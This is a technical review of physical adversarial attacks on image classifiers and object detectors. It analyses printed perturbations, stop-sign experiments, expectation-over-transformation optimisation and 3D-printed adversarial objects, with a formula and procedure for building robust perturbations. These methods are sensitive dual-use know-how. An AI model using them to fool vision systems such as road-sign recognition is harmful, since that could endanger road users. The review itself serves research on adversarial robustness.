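With the least-likely-class method at ε = 16, photographing the chosen pictures restored the right label at a published rate of 87.5 percent. That fits 84 of 96 usable pictures, so the attack survived on 12. All 96 belong in the denominator because a picture was chosen only if the attack worked on the file. For the fast method at the same ε, the rate of 5.1 percent fits 5 of 99, so the attack survived on 94.

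The measure counts any wrong label the network gives a photograph as a success for the attack, including mistakes the network would have made on a photograph of the clean picture. Such mistakes were common. In the experiments with random pictures, photographing clean pictures lowered the network's accuracy on them by about 5 percentage points on average. A fairer test of the perturbation compares photographs of altered pictures with photographs of the clean ones printed beside them.

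### Altered prints compared with clean prints

The table shows that comparison for random pictures. All figures are for top-1 accuracy, and each gap is the accuracy on clean pictures minus the accuracy on altered ones.

| Attack | ε | Clean photographs | Altered photographs | Gap in photographs (points) | Gap in files (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16 | 79.8% | 36.4% | 43.4 | 49.0 |
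| Fast | 8 | 70.6% | 49.0% | 21.6 | 47.1 |
| Fast | 4 | 72.5% | 52.9% | 19.6 | 44.2 |
| Fast | 2 | 65.7% | 54.5% | 11.2 | 36.3 |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 72.9% | 49.0% | 23.9 | 53.0 |
| Basic iterative | 8 | 72.5% | 51.0% | 21.5 | 47.0 |
| Basic iterative | 4 | 63.7% | 48.0% | 15.7 | 61.8 |
| Basic iterative | 2 | 70.7% | 62.6% | 8.1 | 46.1 |
| Least likely class | 16 | 71.1% | 60.0% | 11.1 | 78.4 |
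| Least likely class | 8 | 76.5% | 69.6% | 6.9 | 78.4 |
| Least likely class | 4 | 76.8% | 75.8% | 1.0 | 70.6 |
| Least likely class | 2 | 71.6% | 68.6% | 3.0 | 54.9 |

Perturbations made with the fast method at ε = 16 kept almost all of their effect in the photographs. Kurakin and colleagues note that an attacker using them could expect the network to misclassify about two thirds of the photographs, and to leave the right label out of its top five for about one third. The network also misclassified a fifth of the clean photographs, so the perturbation accounts for 43 percentage points of the top-1 error rate and, by the same subtraction, 24 points of the top-5 error rate.

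Each experiment used about 100 pictures, so the standard error of a gap is 6 or 7 points if the clean and altered photographs are treated as independent samples. It is probably a little smaller, because the same pictures appear in both groups. The gap of 43.4 points is far too large to be explained by chance. The gap of 11.2 points for the fast method at ε = 2 is less than twice its standard error, and the gap of 1.0 point for the least-likely-class method at ε = 4 is one picture out of 99. Averaging the three attacks at ε = 2 still gives a gap of only 7.4 points, with a standard error of about 4. The study therefore provides only weak evidence that the faintest perturbations survived on random pictures.

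The chosen pictures give much stronger evidence. With the fast method at ε = 2, the network correctly classified 88.9 percent of the clean photographs and 49.5 percent of the altered ones, a gap of 39 points with a standard error of about 6. Most viewers would miss a change of 2 steps even on a screen. This is the study's best evidence that a perturbation this faint can survive being printed and photographed, at least when the attacker picks the picture.

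For most of those errors, the right label was still among the network's first five. The first five included the right label for 91.9 percent of the altered photographs, compared with 99.0 percent of the clean ones. Such errors would matter little to someone searching a photo library, but they could matter a great deal to a system that acts on the first label alone, depending on which wrong label came first.

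Some popular accounts overstated the result. Popular Science's *Researchers Have Successfully Tricked A.I. Into Seeing The Wrong Things* reported that the network's first five guesses missed the right answer 97 percent of the time. In the tables of the version submitted to a 2017 conference, the highest such share is 61 percent, for the fast method at ε = 16 on chosen pictures. Every figure near 97 percent in those tables is the share of pictures whose right label was in the first five guesses, so the magazine probably mistook an accuracy rate for an error rate. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a post that Goodfellow co-wrote, called the approach "quite robust" and illustrated it with a printed washer that a classifier labelled "safe". That description fits the fast method at ε = 16 but not the least-likely-class method, which lost most of its effect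 at every ε.

### Why the strongest digital attacks survived worst

At ε = 16, the least-likely-class method was by far the most damaging of the three on the image files, cutting accuracy on randomly chosen pictures to 1.0 percent. On photographs of the printed pictures, accuracy under that method rose to 60.0 percent. The fast method was the weakest of the three on the files but the strongest on the photographs, where accuracy was 36.4 percent.

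Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods find subtler perturbations, which photographing is more likely to destroy. In what they call co-adaptation, the change at one pixel helps the attack only if the changes at many other pixels survive almost unchanged. An iterative attack builds up this dependence by correcting its own earlier steps. The fast method takes only one step, so its perturbations rely less on fine adjustments that a photograph can destroy.

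The size of the changes is another possible reason, because the iterative methods often use less than the full ε. In one set of examples made with a limit of 32, the largest change by the least-likely-class method was 28. But size can't be the whole explanation. In photographs of random pictures, the fast method at ε = 2 produced a gap of 11.2 points and the least-likely-class method at ε = 16 produced a gap of 11.1, although the second method's limit was eight times as large.

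For both iterative methods, the destruction rate was higher on the chosen pictures than on random ones at every ε, which Kurakin and colleagues had not expected. The attack had succeeded with high confidence on the chosen pictures, so one would expect it to survive the camera more often on them, as it did with the fast method.

| Attack | Random, ε = 16 | Chosen, ε = 16 | Random, ε = 2 | Chosen, ε = 2 |
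|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 12.5% | 5.1% | 61.1% | 49.5% |
| Basic iterative | 40.4% | 60.0% | 71.7% | 80.8% |
| Least likely class | 72.2% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 93.1% |

They again attribute this to co-adaptation, in which an iterative method reaches very high confidence through fine adjustments that photographing destroys. If so, the network's confidence in a wrong label for the digital image poorly predicts whether a print will fool it. An attacker would do better to photograph some test prints and keep the ones that still fool the network.

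But the choice of pictures may explain part of this result. The network correctly classified 64 to 80 percent of the clean photographs in the random experiments, and 89 to 96 percent when the pictures were chosen with the iterative methods. Those pictures were easier, so once photographing had weakened the perturbation, the network was more likely to return to the right label. For pictures chosen with the fast method, the figure was only 77 to 89 percent, probably because that method seldom makes the network confidently wrong about an easy picture.

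Comparing the chosen pictures with their own clean photographs removes much of the attacker's apparent disadvantage. For the basic iterative method at ε = 16, the gap between clean and adversarial photographs was 33.3 points on chosen pictures and 23.9 on random ones, so by this measure choosing the pictures did not hurt the attacker. For the least-likely-class method, the gaps were 8.3 and 11.1 points, too close to tell apart with samples of this size. The difference between the attacks on random pictures is therefore better evidence for co-adaptation than the difference between chosen and random pictures. A better test would stop the iterative attack on the same pictures at different levels of confidence and photograph the results.

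### Which changes do the damage

Printing and photographing an image changes it in many ways at once. To study some of these changes separately, Kurakin and colleagues applied simple transformations to image files and computed the destruction rate for each transformation. They used the same 1,000 randomly chosen pictures throughout and reported detailed results for ε = 16.

| Transformation | Range tested | Destruction rate |
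|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 30 steps darker to 30 steps brighter | Below 5% for the fast and basic iterative methods, below 20% for the least-likely-class method |
| Contrast | 0.7 to 1.2 times the original | Same as for brightness |
| Gaussian blur | Standard deviation of 0.4 to 2 pixels | Higher, up to 80–90% for iterative methods across blur, noise and JPEG |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation of 5 to 20 steps | Same as for blur |
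| JPEG compression | Quality 10 to 100 | Same as for blur |

As in the photographs, the fast method's pictures survived best and the least-likely-class method's worst. No transformation destroyed every adversarial picture. Across the three attacks, photographing randomly chosen pictures at ε = 16 gave destruction rates between 12.5 and 72.2 percent, within the range that blur, noise or JPEG compression could produce on files.

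A brightness change of 30 steps is nearly twice as large as the perturbation, but it did little to weaken the perturbation's effect. It shifts all pixel values equally, so the differences between neighbouring pixels stay the same except where values hit 0 or 255. Blur reduces those differences, especially in fine patterns. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel leaves about 1 percent of the contrast in a pattern that alternates from each pixel to the next, but 73 percent in a pattern that repeats every eight pixels. In the examples that Kurakin and colleagues printed, the iterative perturbations looked finer than the fast ones, which is consistent with their losing more of their effect.

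The effect of noise is harder to explain with the linear argument. For a linear model with the bell-curve weights assumed earlier, a directed change of 16 steps shifts the score about 330 times as much as typical noise of 20 steps, so noise should hardly matter. But in the experiment, noise destroyed more adversarial pictures than changes in brightness or contrast did. The most likely reason is co-adaptation, which the linear formula leaves out.

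Sensor noise was probably not the main reason some adversarial examples stopped working when photographed. The weakest synthetic noise had a standard deviation of 5 steps, already more than the 4 or so that a small sensor might produce in a dim room. Shrinking the photograph would have reduced the real noise further by averaging pixels. If six pictures filled most of a 12-megapixel photograph, each original pixel would have covered about three sensor pixels in each direction, and shrinking the picture to its original size would have cut independent noise to about a third. JPEG compression is also an unlikely main cause, because phones normally save photographs at qualities near the top of the range that Kurakin and colleagues tested. Fine detail was more likely lost in the printer, in the lens and in the resampling after the QR codes were located, but the experiment did not isolate this effect.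 None of the five synthetic tests imitated halftone printing, ink colours or a shift of a fraction of a pixel, and none combined several transformations.

### The phone app

Kurakin and colleagues also demonstrated a black-box attack, meaning one against a network they had not used to compute the perturbations. They pointed a phone running the TensorFlow camera demo, an open-source app, at several printed pictures. The app labeled the clean prints correctly and the altered ones incorrectly. They published a video and repeated the demonstration live at GeekPwn 2016, a hacking contest.

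The app is closer to a working product than a set of cropped photographs. According to TensorFlow's description, it classifies camera frames in real time and displays the top results over the image. It didn't require anyone to take a photograph, find QR codes or straighten the picture, so at least some perturbations worked without the main experiment's careful realignment.

The demonstration proves that a black-box attack with a printed picture can succeed, but it is weak evidence of how often one does. Kurakin and colleagues didn't report how many prints they tried or a success rate, and a demonstration naturally uses prints that work. The app's model also came from Google's Inception family, like the one the attackers used, which makes transfer easier. These results therefore can't be used to estimate the risk to an unfamiliar system.

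### Conditions the experiment left out

Kurakin and colleagues did not test human observers. They judged for themselves that changes up to ε = 16 look like slight noise, but people in later viewing tests noticed changes half that size on a screen. Printing may hide some of the pattern, so those tests may overstate how visible the prints were. Still, the fast method had the largest and most reliable effect in the study, and people were most likely to see its perturbations. A computer scientist's blog post, *Thoughts on "Adversarial examples in the physical world"* (2016), made this point soon after the paper appeared, but added that a bird altered this way still looked like a noisy picture of a bird.

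In the same post, the blogger asked whether a photographed picture kept the particular wrong label it had in the file, and guessed that it probably did. The published rates measure only whether the right label returned. The difference may not matter to an attacker who just wants a stop sign to go unrecognised, but it does to one who wants it read as a specific other sign. For that attacker, at most 12 of the 96 pictures in the worked example succeeded, because some of the 12 that survived may have changed to a different wrong label when photographed.

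The 2016 attacks also did not model the physical transformation while computing the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues expected attacks that did so to succeed more often, so the 2016 figures are not an upper limit on what a faint perturbation can do. Xu, Szyller and colleagues later used this approach with a real printer and phone in the loop, in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024).

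In other respects the conditions favoured the attack. Every target was a flat sheet of paper, photographed indoors, almost square to the lens and close enough for software to read the QR codes. The experiment did not test curved or moving objects, or a range of distances. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, says the printed examples seemed to work only directly in front of the camera, when lighting, distance and angle varied little. In 2017, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* used the destruction rate to measure the effect of moving the camera further away.

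## The objection from distance and angle, and the reply, 2017 to 2018

Kurakin and colleagues photographed their prints up close and almost head-on, but a camera in a moving car films a road sign from many distances and several angles. In July 2017, Jiajun Lu, Hussein Sibai, Evan Fabry and David Forsyth of the University of Illinois argued that this variety protects the car. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, they suggested that adversarial examples might be a curiosity with little practical impact, unless someone could make one that works from most viewpoints.

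### Why a perturbation depends on distance

The argument is that a camera's resolution is fixed, so a sign's width in pixels is inversely proportional to its distance and grows eightfold as a car drives from 40 metres away to 5. At long range, the sensor averages away the fine parts of a perturbation. Close up, each printed pixel spreads over several sensor pixels, making the pattern coarser than the one the attacker computed. The sign stays recognisable because the detector learned from signs of many sizes, but nothing makes the perturbation work at as many sizes. It should therefore fool the detector over a short stretch of road at most, and a car that takes a majority vote over recent frames should still stop. The Illinois group also expected attacks to be weakest at long range, so the vote would begin with many correct frames.

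Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, had already found this asymmetry in image files. They applied three ImageNet networks to a cropped region of each altered picture, which changes the position and scale of the object and the perturbation. If a network is roughly linear near a picture, its score for the crop is the sum of a term from the clean object and a term from the perturbation. The networks had learned to handle objects at many positions and scales, so cropping barely reduced the first term. It shrank the second, and accuracy returned almost to its level without an attack. Even an attacker who planned for one crop gained little, because the defender could use a different one.

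### The stop-sign experiment

The Illinois group took 180 photographs of stop signs from a car window and used them to attack two systems. They altered 100 of the signs to attack YOLO, a widely used object detector. The other system was a traffic-sign classifier that they trained partly on 150 of the photographs, which left 30 signs to alter. They made three altered versions of each sign, using the fast method, the iterative method and L-BFGS, an older optimisation method that looks for a small change to produce a chosen output. They set ε to 51, a fifth of the full range.

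They printed all the clean and altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a webcam at 0.5 and 1.5 metres. A large American stop sign is about 3.6 times as wide as an A4 sheet, so if the printed sign filled the page, these distances correspond to roughly 1.8 and 5.4 metres from a real one. They ran the detector on all the photographs, including those of signs altered to fool the classifier. The table shows the share of signs the detector recognised, grouped by the network used to compute the perturbations. The clean rows cover the unaltered versions of the same signs.

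| Perturbations computed on | Version of the sign | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Clean | 65% | 28% |
| Detector | Fast | 57% | 29% |
| Detector | Iterative | 29% | 27% |
| Detector | L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |
| Classifier | Clean | 67% | 30% |
| Classifier | Fast | 47% | 7% |
| Classifier | Iterative | 40% | 20% |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 67% | 34% |

Against the detector, the iterative method cut recognition by 36 percentage points at 0.5 metres and by 1 point at 1.5 metres. The published destruction rates seem to count only signs whose clean print the detector found at the same distance, which was 65 signs at 0.5 metres and 28 at 1.5. If so, the iterative perturbation hid 44 of the 65 signs at 0.5 metres but only 4 of the 28 at 1.5. At 1.5 metres the detector also found 3 altered signs whose clean versions it had missed, so the 4 losses look like ordinary detector error. The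 28 signs were probably the clearest in the set and so the hardest to hide, which may explain part of the difference.

For the drive-by test, the group printed signs on posters, attached them one at a time to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times. A webcam on the windscreen fed the detector two frames per second. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. In one run it labelled a sign "sports ball" in two frames and recognised it in all the others. The group attributed the two errors to low resolution and the detector's natural error rate. They did not report how many runs they made or what share of frames the detector got right. The sample of frames was also small, since a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 7 metres between frames.

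They ran only a small test of angle. The detector recognised a poster altered with the fast method from 20 centimetres to 2 metres away. But at about 20 centimetres, it consistently labelled the altered sign "toilet" from one angle, while still recognising the clean sign.

### Limits of the experiment

A perturbation with an ε of 51 is plainly visible. It is more than three times the largest that Kurakin and colleagues printed, and Luo and colleagues, who inspected a few hundred examples themselves, judged that sign-based perturbations become visible at about 15. The Illinois group chose a large ε to favour the attacker, which makes the attack's failure at 1.5 metres more impressive. They report that smaller values had even less effect in physical tests but give no figures, so their experiment provides no direct measurements of faint perturbations.

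Even on clean signs, the detector missed 72 percent at 1.5 metres, so an attack had few correct detections left to prevent. If it missed the sign at the same rate in the frames from a single approach, a majority vote over those frames would miss an unaltered stop sign too.

The attack on the detector was weaker than it could have been because it pushed the whole output towards zero, including the coordinates of the boxes, when it needed to lower only the confidence that a stop sign was present. The group acknowledged that this was not ideal. As a check, they also showed the detector the signs altered to fool the classifier. On these, the fast method worked better at the longer distance, hiding 6 of 20 signs at 0.5 metres and 7 of 9 at 1.5 metres, counting only signs whose clean print the detector recognised. The group's explanation is that perturbations computed on the classifier were coarser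 and so survived better from further away.

Nine signs are too few for a reliable rate, but the result weakens the argument for voting. If each perturbation has a distance at which it works best, that distance may be long, and the classifier may be wrong from the first frames. Suppose a car at 50 kilometres per hour takes a majority vote over the last second of video, during which it covers 14 metres. A perturbation that works from 30 metres down to 10 would make the vote wrong from 23 metres down to 3, and 23 metres is roughly the distance a car needs to stop from that speed. The car would still be safe if it remembered recognising the sign earlier. Without that memory, the vote fails against any perturbation that works over a threefold range of distance. The Illinois group had not tried to build one, and all of their attacks used a single fixed view.

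### Optimising for many views at once

Athalye (2017) replied within days in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post on OpenAI's website dated 17 July. He agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. In one example, an attack made Inception v3 label a picture of a cat "desktop computer", but enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the label "tabby cat". That zoom moves the outermost pixels of a picture 299 pixels wide by about 0.3 of a pixel. Athalye then made one altered picture that kept its wrong label at every scale he wanted, and another that also withstood rotation, shifts, noise and changes of brightness.

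Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed the method in full and named it expectation over transformation, or EOT. Instead of raising the probability of a wrong label in one picture, the attacker raises its average over many simulated views. Let x be the original, x′ the altered version and y* the label the attacker wants. Let T be the range of viewing conditions, with a probability for each, and let t be one condition drawn from it, so that t(x′) is the picture that reaches the classifier. The attacker looks for the x′ that maximises

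E_(t∼T) [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

E is the average over draws of t, and P is the probability that the classifier assigns to the label. LAB is a colour space in which equal distances correspond roughly to equally noticeable differences, so the second term penalises visible change, with weight λ. This term compares the two versions as they appear in the simulated photograph, since a large change to a part of the surface that the camera hardly sees matters little. The method has no fixed ε, because Athalye and colleagues replaced their initial limit on the average distance with this penalty, which is easier to optimise.

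For a three-dimensional object, x is the texture, the flat picture that a program wraps around the object's shape. Each optimisation step uses a batch of 40 views. Computing new poses is slow, so Athalye and colleagues kept up to 32 views from the previous step and drew at least 8 new ones. For each view, a renderer works out which texture points appear at which pixels. Each pixel of the simulated photograph is then a weighted sum of texture values plus a background constant, so the whole photograph is Mx′ + b, where M holds the weights and b the background constants.

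The classifier processes the 40 pictures, and the program computes the objective for each. It then computes the gradient with respect to each picture, uses M to convert that into a gradient with respect to the texture, and averages the results. It changes the texture slightly in the direction of the average, clips any value outside the permitted range, and repeats the process with another batch.

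Averaging over views cancels the effect of changes that help in some views and hurt equally in others. Suppose that raising one texture value by a step adds 3 to the target label's score in half of the views and subtracts 3 in the other half, as can happen when a fine pattern shifts by a pixel. The average effect is zero, so EOT leaves that value unchanged. Raising a second value adds 1 in every view, so EOT raises it. An attack computed for a single view would rely mostly on the first value.

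The ranges Athalye and colleagues simulated limit what their results can show. The table gives brightness, colour and noise as shares of the full range, and camera distance in the renderer's units.

| Condition | Flat pictures | 3D objects in simulation | 3D objects for printing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.9 to 1.4 | – | – |
| Camera distance | – | 2.5 to 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Rotation | −22.5° to 22.5° | Any | Any |
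| Sideways and vertical shift | Any that keeps the picture in frame | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Background | – | Solid colours | Solid colours |
| Brightness, added | −0.05 to 0.05 | – | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Brightness, multiplied | – | – | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Each colour channel, added | – | – | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Each colour channel, multiplied | – | – | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Noise, standard deviation | 0 to 0.1 | – | 0 to 0.1 |

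Noise of 0.1 is about 25 steps, roughly six times what a small sensor might produce in a dim room. The two rows for colour channels allow for large printing errors. The printed colours differed noticeably from the digital texture and varied from one print to the next.

### Results in simulation and on printed objects

For the flat pictures, Athalye and colleagues took the first 1,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, altered each one to make Inception v3 give it a randomly chosen target label, and tested each altered picture under 1,000 new random transformations. On average, Inception v3 gave the target label 96.4 percent of the time and the correct label 0.9 percent of the time. It classified the unaltered pictures correctly 70 percent of the time under the same kinds of transformation. The least successful altered picture got its target label 80.1 percent of the time.

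They also computed textures for ten digital 3D models, including a barrel, a dog, a sofa and a taxi, with 20 random targets for each. Over 100 random views per texture, the classifier gave the target label 83.4 percent of the time on average. The results varied much more than those for flat pictures, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points compared with 4.4, because a minority of textures worked poorly.

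These tests drew their views from the same ranges as the optimisation, so they show that EOT works under the conditions it simulates. To test whether those conditions are close enough to reality, Athalye and colleagues photographed two objects made with a commercial colour 3D printer, taking 100 pictures of each while walking around it and moving the camera up and down.

| Object | Target label | Gave target label | Gave another wrong label | Gave correct label |
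|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects in every photograph, so the perturbations caused nearly all of these errors. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle. An attacker who only wanted the turtle to go unrecognised would have succeeded in 98 of 100 photographs.

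This test was harder than the one in 2016 in two ways. Nobody used QR codes to straighten the photographs, and the attack had to produce one particular wrong label, chosen at random in advance. But a hundred photographs of one turtle are weak evidence about other objects, and the baseball's much lower rate suggests that objects differ. The research group's announcement, LabSix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), overstated the turtle's 82 percent rate by claiming that it was classified as a rifle "at every viewpoint".

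The turtle is also good evidence that adversarial examples can survive sensor noise. Athalye and colleagues optimised it to withstand far more noise than a working camera normally adds, along with large errors in colour and brightness, and the classifier gave the chosen label to most real photographs of it.

### The price of a wider range

When a perturbation must work in every view in a set, adding views can rule out perturbations that worked before but can't make a failed one succeed. The smallest successful perturbation therefore stays the same size or grows.

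EOT maximises the average effect, and the example with two texture values gives an idea of how much larger a change this requires. An attack on a single view can use both values, with effects of 3 and 1, and gains 4 for each step of change. EOT can rely only on the second value and gains 1 per step, so it needs a change four times as large for the same effect. In a real network, the increase depends on how often the gradients reverse from one view to the next, and the zoom of 1.002 suggests that this happens very easily for ordinary attacks.

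In December, three of the four Illinois researchers compared two of OpenAI's altered cat images in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). The image that withstood only changes of scale had slightly blurred fur, which they thought most observers would miss. The one that withstood changes of both scale and orientation had visible artifacts, and they thought few people would believe it was unaltered. The three had a stake in the dispute and did not run a viewing test, but the two images were made by the same method and differ mainly in the range of conditions they withstood.

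Their own experiments support the same conclusion. They used a procedure similar to EOT, but averaged over frames from real videos instead of simulated views. Each iteration moved every pixel value one step up or down, in whichever direction lowered the average confidence of Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector. Tiny changes were enough to hide a stop sign or a face in a single picture. They also tried to hide one person's face in five videos, using 60 frames to compute the perturbation and 40 frames from other videos to test it. Small changes were no longer enough. The table shows how many faces the detector still found in the digitally altered frames.

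| Size of perturbation | Frames used to compute it | New frames |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 of 60 | 29 of 40 |
| Medium | 7 of 60 | 27 of 40 |
| Large | 0 of 60 | 1 of 40 |

Overfitting may explain some of this. A perturbation tuned to the same 60 frames can depend on details specific to those frames, whereas EOT keeps sampling new views. With more footage, a smaller perturbation might have worked. For stop signs, penalizing the size of the perturbation changed its pattern but did not make it small.

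Lu and colleagues hid ten stop signs from a detector with small changes, each made for a single picture. Halving the picture's resolution and enlarging it again let the detector find all ten. The same treatment did little against the larger changes they had made to work across many views. The detector found 12 of those 260 signs before the treatment and 27 after it. This fits the idea that an attack has to use coarse patterns to survive changes of view, which people also see most easily.

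Athalye and colleagues also reported the sizes of their changes, but their figures are a poor measure of how large the changes had to be. In the final version of their paper, the average distance per pixel between altered and original pictures is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ for flat pictures and about a hundred times that, 5.9 × 10⁻³, for 3D objects. In an earlier version, they gave 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ and said they had measured distance in red, green and blue values. In the final version, they say they measured it in LAB. The figure for flat pictures did not change when the units did, so it is probably left over from the earlier version.

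A rough calculation supports this. If "per pixel" means the total length of the change divided by the number of pixels, then 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ in LAB would be a typical change of less than a fiftieth of a unit, while people need a difference of one or two units to notice anything. Rounding to whole pixel values would erase most of such a change. If the figure is instead in red, green and blue values, it comes to about 2.5 steps per value, which is more believable. The hundredfold difference therefore probably comes mostly from the units. Even in matching units, the comparison could not isolate the effect of a wider range of conditions, because the two experiments also differ in their pictures and in the share of each picture that the attacker could alter.

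Athalye and colleagues wrote that many of their examples were "truly imperceptible", while others "exhibit noticeable perturbations". They required only that a person could still identify the original object, and they ran no viewing test. LAB distance compares colours pixel by pixel, but Sen and colleagues' viewers noticed some patterns much sooner than others of similar size. Lu and colleagues described the patterns on the printed objects as visible. Athalye and colleagues expected a more accurate printer to allow smaller changes.

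### What remained of the objection

Results with EOT refuted the general claim that changes of viewpoint destroy adversarial examples. The attacks that failed in the stop-sign experiment were not designed to withstand such changes, and an attacker who plans for them can make one object that fools a classifier from most directions. Defences that transform a picture at random have the same weakness, since an attacker can include those transformations in T. Athalye and colleagues note that EOT must fail if the attacker is allowed too little change or the range of conditions is too wide. In the extreme case, no perturbation could survive a transformation that replaced every pixel with a random value.

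The reply answered the argument about distance less fully than the one about angle. The simulated camera's distance from the turtle ranged from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2, and the scale of the flat pictures varied by a factor of about 1.6. The Illinois group had compared distances that differed by a factor of 3, and an approaching car's distance changes by a factor of 8 or more. Lu and colleagues pointed out that the printed objects had fooled the classifier only from a roughly fixed distance.

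EOT also did not show whether a detector would be as easy to fool as Inception v3, which classified pictures dominated by one object. In October 2017 the Illinois group reported that standard detectors still recognised stop signs that other researchers had altered to fool a classifier. Lu and colleagues printed three of the patterns they had computed against Faster R-CNN, stuck them on a real stop sign and filmed them from a passing car. The detector found the two less altered signs about as often as a clean sign nearby, one in 65 percent of frames compared with 58 percent for the clean sign, and the other in 43 percent compared with 48 percent. The third sign had by far the most extreme pattern, and the detector found it in 37 percent of frames, compared with 74 percent for the clean sign.

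The results for the third sign depended strongly on distance. Adding up the published counts for different backgrounds and print brightness gives these detection rates:

| Distance | Altered sign | Clean sign |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 16% (14 of 89) | 56% (48 of 85) |
| Medium | 16% (8 of 51) | 78% (40 of 51) |
| Near | 81% (56 of 69) | 91% (63 of 69) |

The altered sign was 30 inches wide, compared with 20 for the clean one, which probably made it easier to detect and so led the test to understate the attack's effect. Even so, the pattern stopped working at close range, although it was obvious to people and had been optimised for an approaching camera. The Illinois group had expected the detector to be correct in the early frames and at risk of error in the later ones. Instead, it missed the sign at long and medium range and found it only when the car was already close, perhaps too late to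 stop smoothly.

Distance still limits physical attacks, including ones with strong, visible patterns. *AdvScene* (2026) tested adversarial patches over ranges of distance and viewing angle. Of the common techniques it tested, only EOT with strong transformations considerably widened the region in which a patch worked, while EOT with mild ones helped only slightly. In *AngleRoCL* (2025), patches designed to work from many angles had a success rate of 87.3 percent at the longer of two distances, 4.4 percentage points lower than at the shorter. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports that printed patches tend to perform erratically, and names ambient lighting and losses in the imaging process as likely reasons.

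## Why attackers turned to visible patterns, 2016 to 2020 and since

Most physical attacks after the first printed examples did not try to be invisible. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) explained why in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Digital perturbations can be so small that a camera will probably not register them, so the sensor limits how faint a physical one can be. Eykholt and colleagues did not measure that limit.

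In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) fooled a face-recognition network in every attempt when they could alter any pixel on a digital face, with an average change of only 1.7 steps. But printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 steps per pixel, about 13 times as large. They concluded that the faint perturbation was unlikely to work on a real face.

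An error of 22.9 steps need not erase a directed change of 1.7, because random errors mostly cancel in a network's score and a printer's colour errors shift neighbouring pixels together. Some of Kurakin and colleagues' pictures at ε = 2 still fooled the network after printing. For a sign seen from a distance, the camera's resolution is a firmer limit than its errors.

### What reaches the camera and what reaches the eye

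An object of width W at distance Z spans f · W / Z pixels in a photograph, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 1,000, which gives a field of view just under 90 degrees in a picture 1,920 pixels wide. A stop sign 0.75 metres wide then spans 75 pixels at 10 metres and 15 pixels at 50 metres.

To record a repeating pattern, a sensor needs at least two pixels per cycle, one for the light stripe and one for the dark. At 50 metres the sign is 15 pixels wide, so the sensor can record at most 7.5 cycles across it, or about 7 in practice. Finer patterns average out or appear as false, coarser ones.

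How easily a person sees a pattern depends on its number of cycles per degree of the field of view. The sign covers 4.3 degrees from 10 metres away, so a pattern with 7.5 cycles across the sign has about 1.7 cycles per degree. In daylight the eye is most sensitive to brightness patterns of very roughly 2 to 5 cycles per degree, and it stops resolving them somewhere between 30 and 60. The table compares the 7.5-cycle pattern with one of 150 cycles, the finest that a picture 300 pixels wide can hold.

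| Distance | Coarse: camera pixels per cycle | Coarse: cycles per degree for a person | Fine: camera pixels per cycle | Fine: cycles per degree for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 50 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 10 m | 10 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 35 |
| 50 m | 2 | 8.7 | 0.1 | 175 |

At 10 metres this camera cannot resolve the fine pattern, which is also close to the limit of human eyesight. At 2 metres both the camera and the eye can resolve it. Both can resolve the coarse pattern at every distance in the table.

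Whether a person sees the coarse pattern also depends on its contrast, which is the difference between the brightest and darkest light divided by their sum. Suppose the pattern alternates between 4 steps above and 4 steps below mid-grey (128). Light rises roughly as the stored value to the power of 2.2, so the contrast is about 2.2 × 4/128, or 7 percent. On a plain surface, that would be well above the rough textbook threshold for plain stripes in good light, which is 1 percent or less near the stripe widths the eye sees best.

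Patterns are harder to see in photographs than on plain surfaces, and viewers in Sen and colleagues' study missed some changes much larger than 4 steps. A road sign is closer to a plain surface, and Eykholt and colleagues chose signs partly because their visual simplicity makes perturbations hard to hide.

Noise too fine for people to see therefore tends to be lost on a distant camera as well, and a pattern coarse enough for the camera to record is usually visible to people. Some faint attacks may still work. A camera with twice the focal length in pixels records the same detail from twice as far away. The eye is also less sensitive to fine colour patterns than to fine brightness patterns, though colour reconstruction and JPEG compression weaken fine colour patterns too. A driver may also pass a visible pattern without noticing it.

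Distance also leaves the attacker fewer pixel values to change. A sign 15 pixels wide has at most 15 × 15 × 3 = 675 values, compared with 268,203 in a picture of 299 by 299 pixels. The attacker therefore has to change each value more to shift the network's output by the same amount, unless the network gives those values much larger weights. A network that can recognise a sign from 675 values probably does give them somewhat larger weights.

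### Eyeglass frames and patches

Attackers can get around these limits by making a perturbation strong but confining it to a small area. In a linear model whose weights are all the same size, changing 6.5 percent of the pixels by 100 steps has the same effect as changing every pixel by 6.5 steps. They can also choose a coarse pattern that a camera records well.

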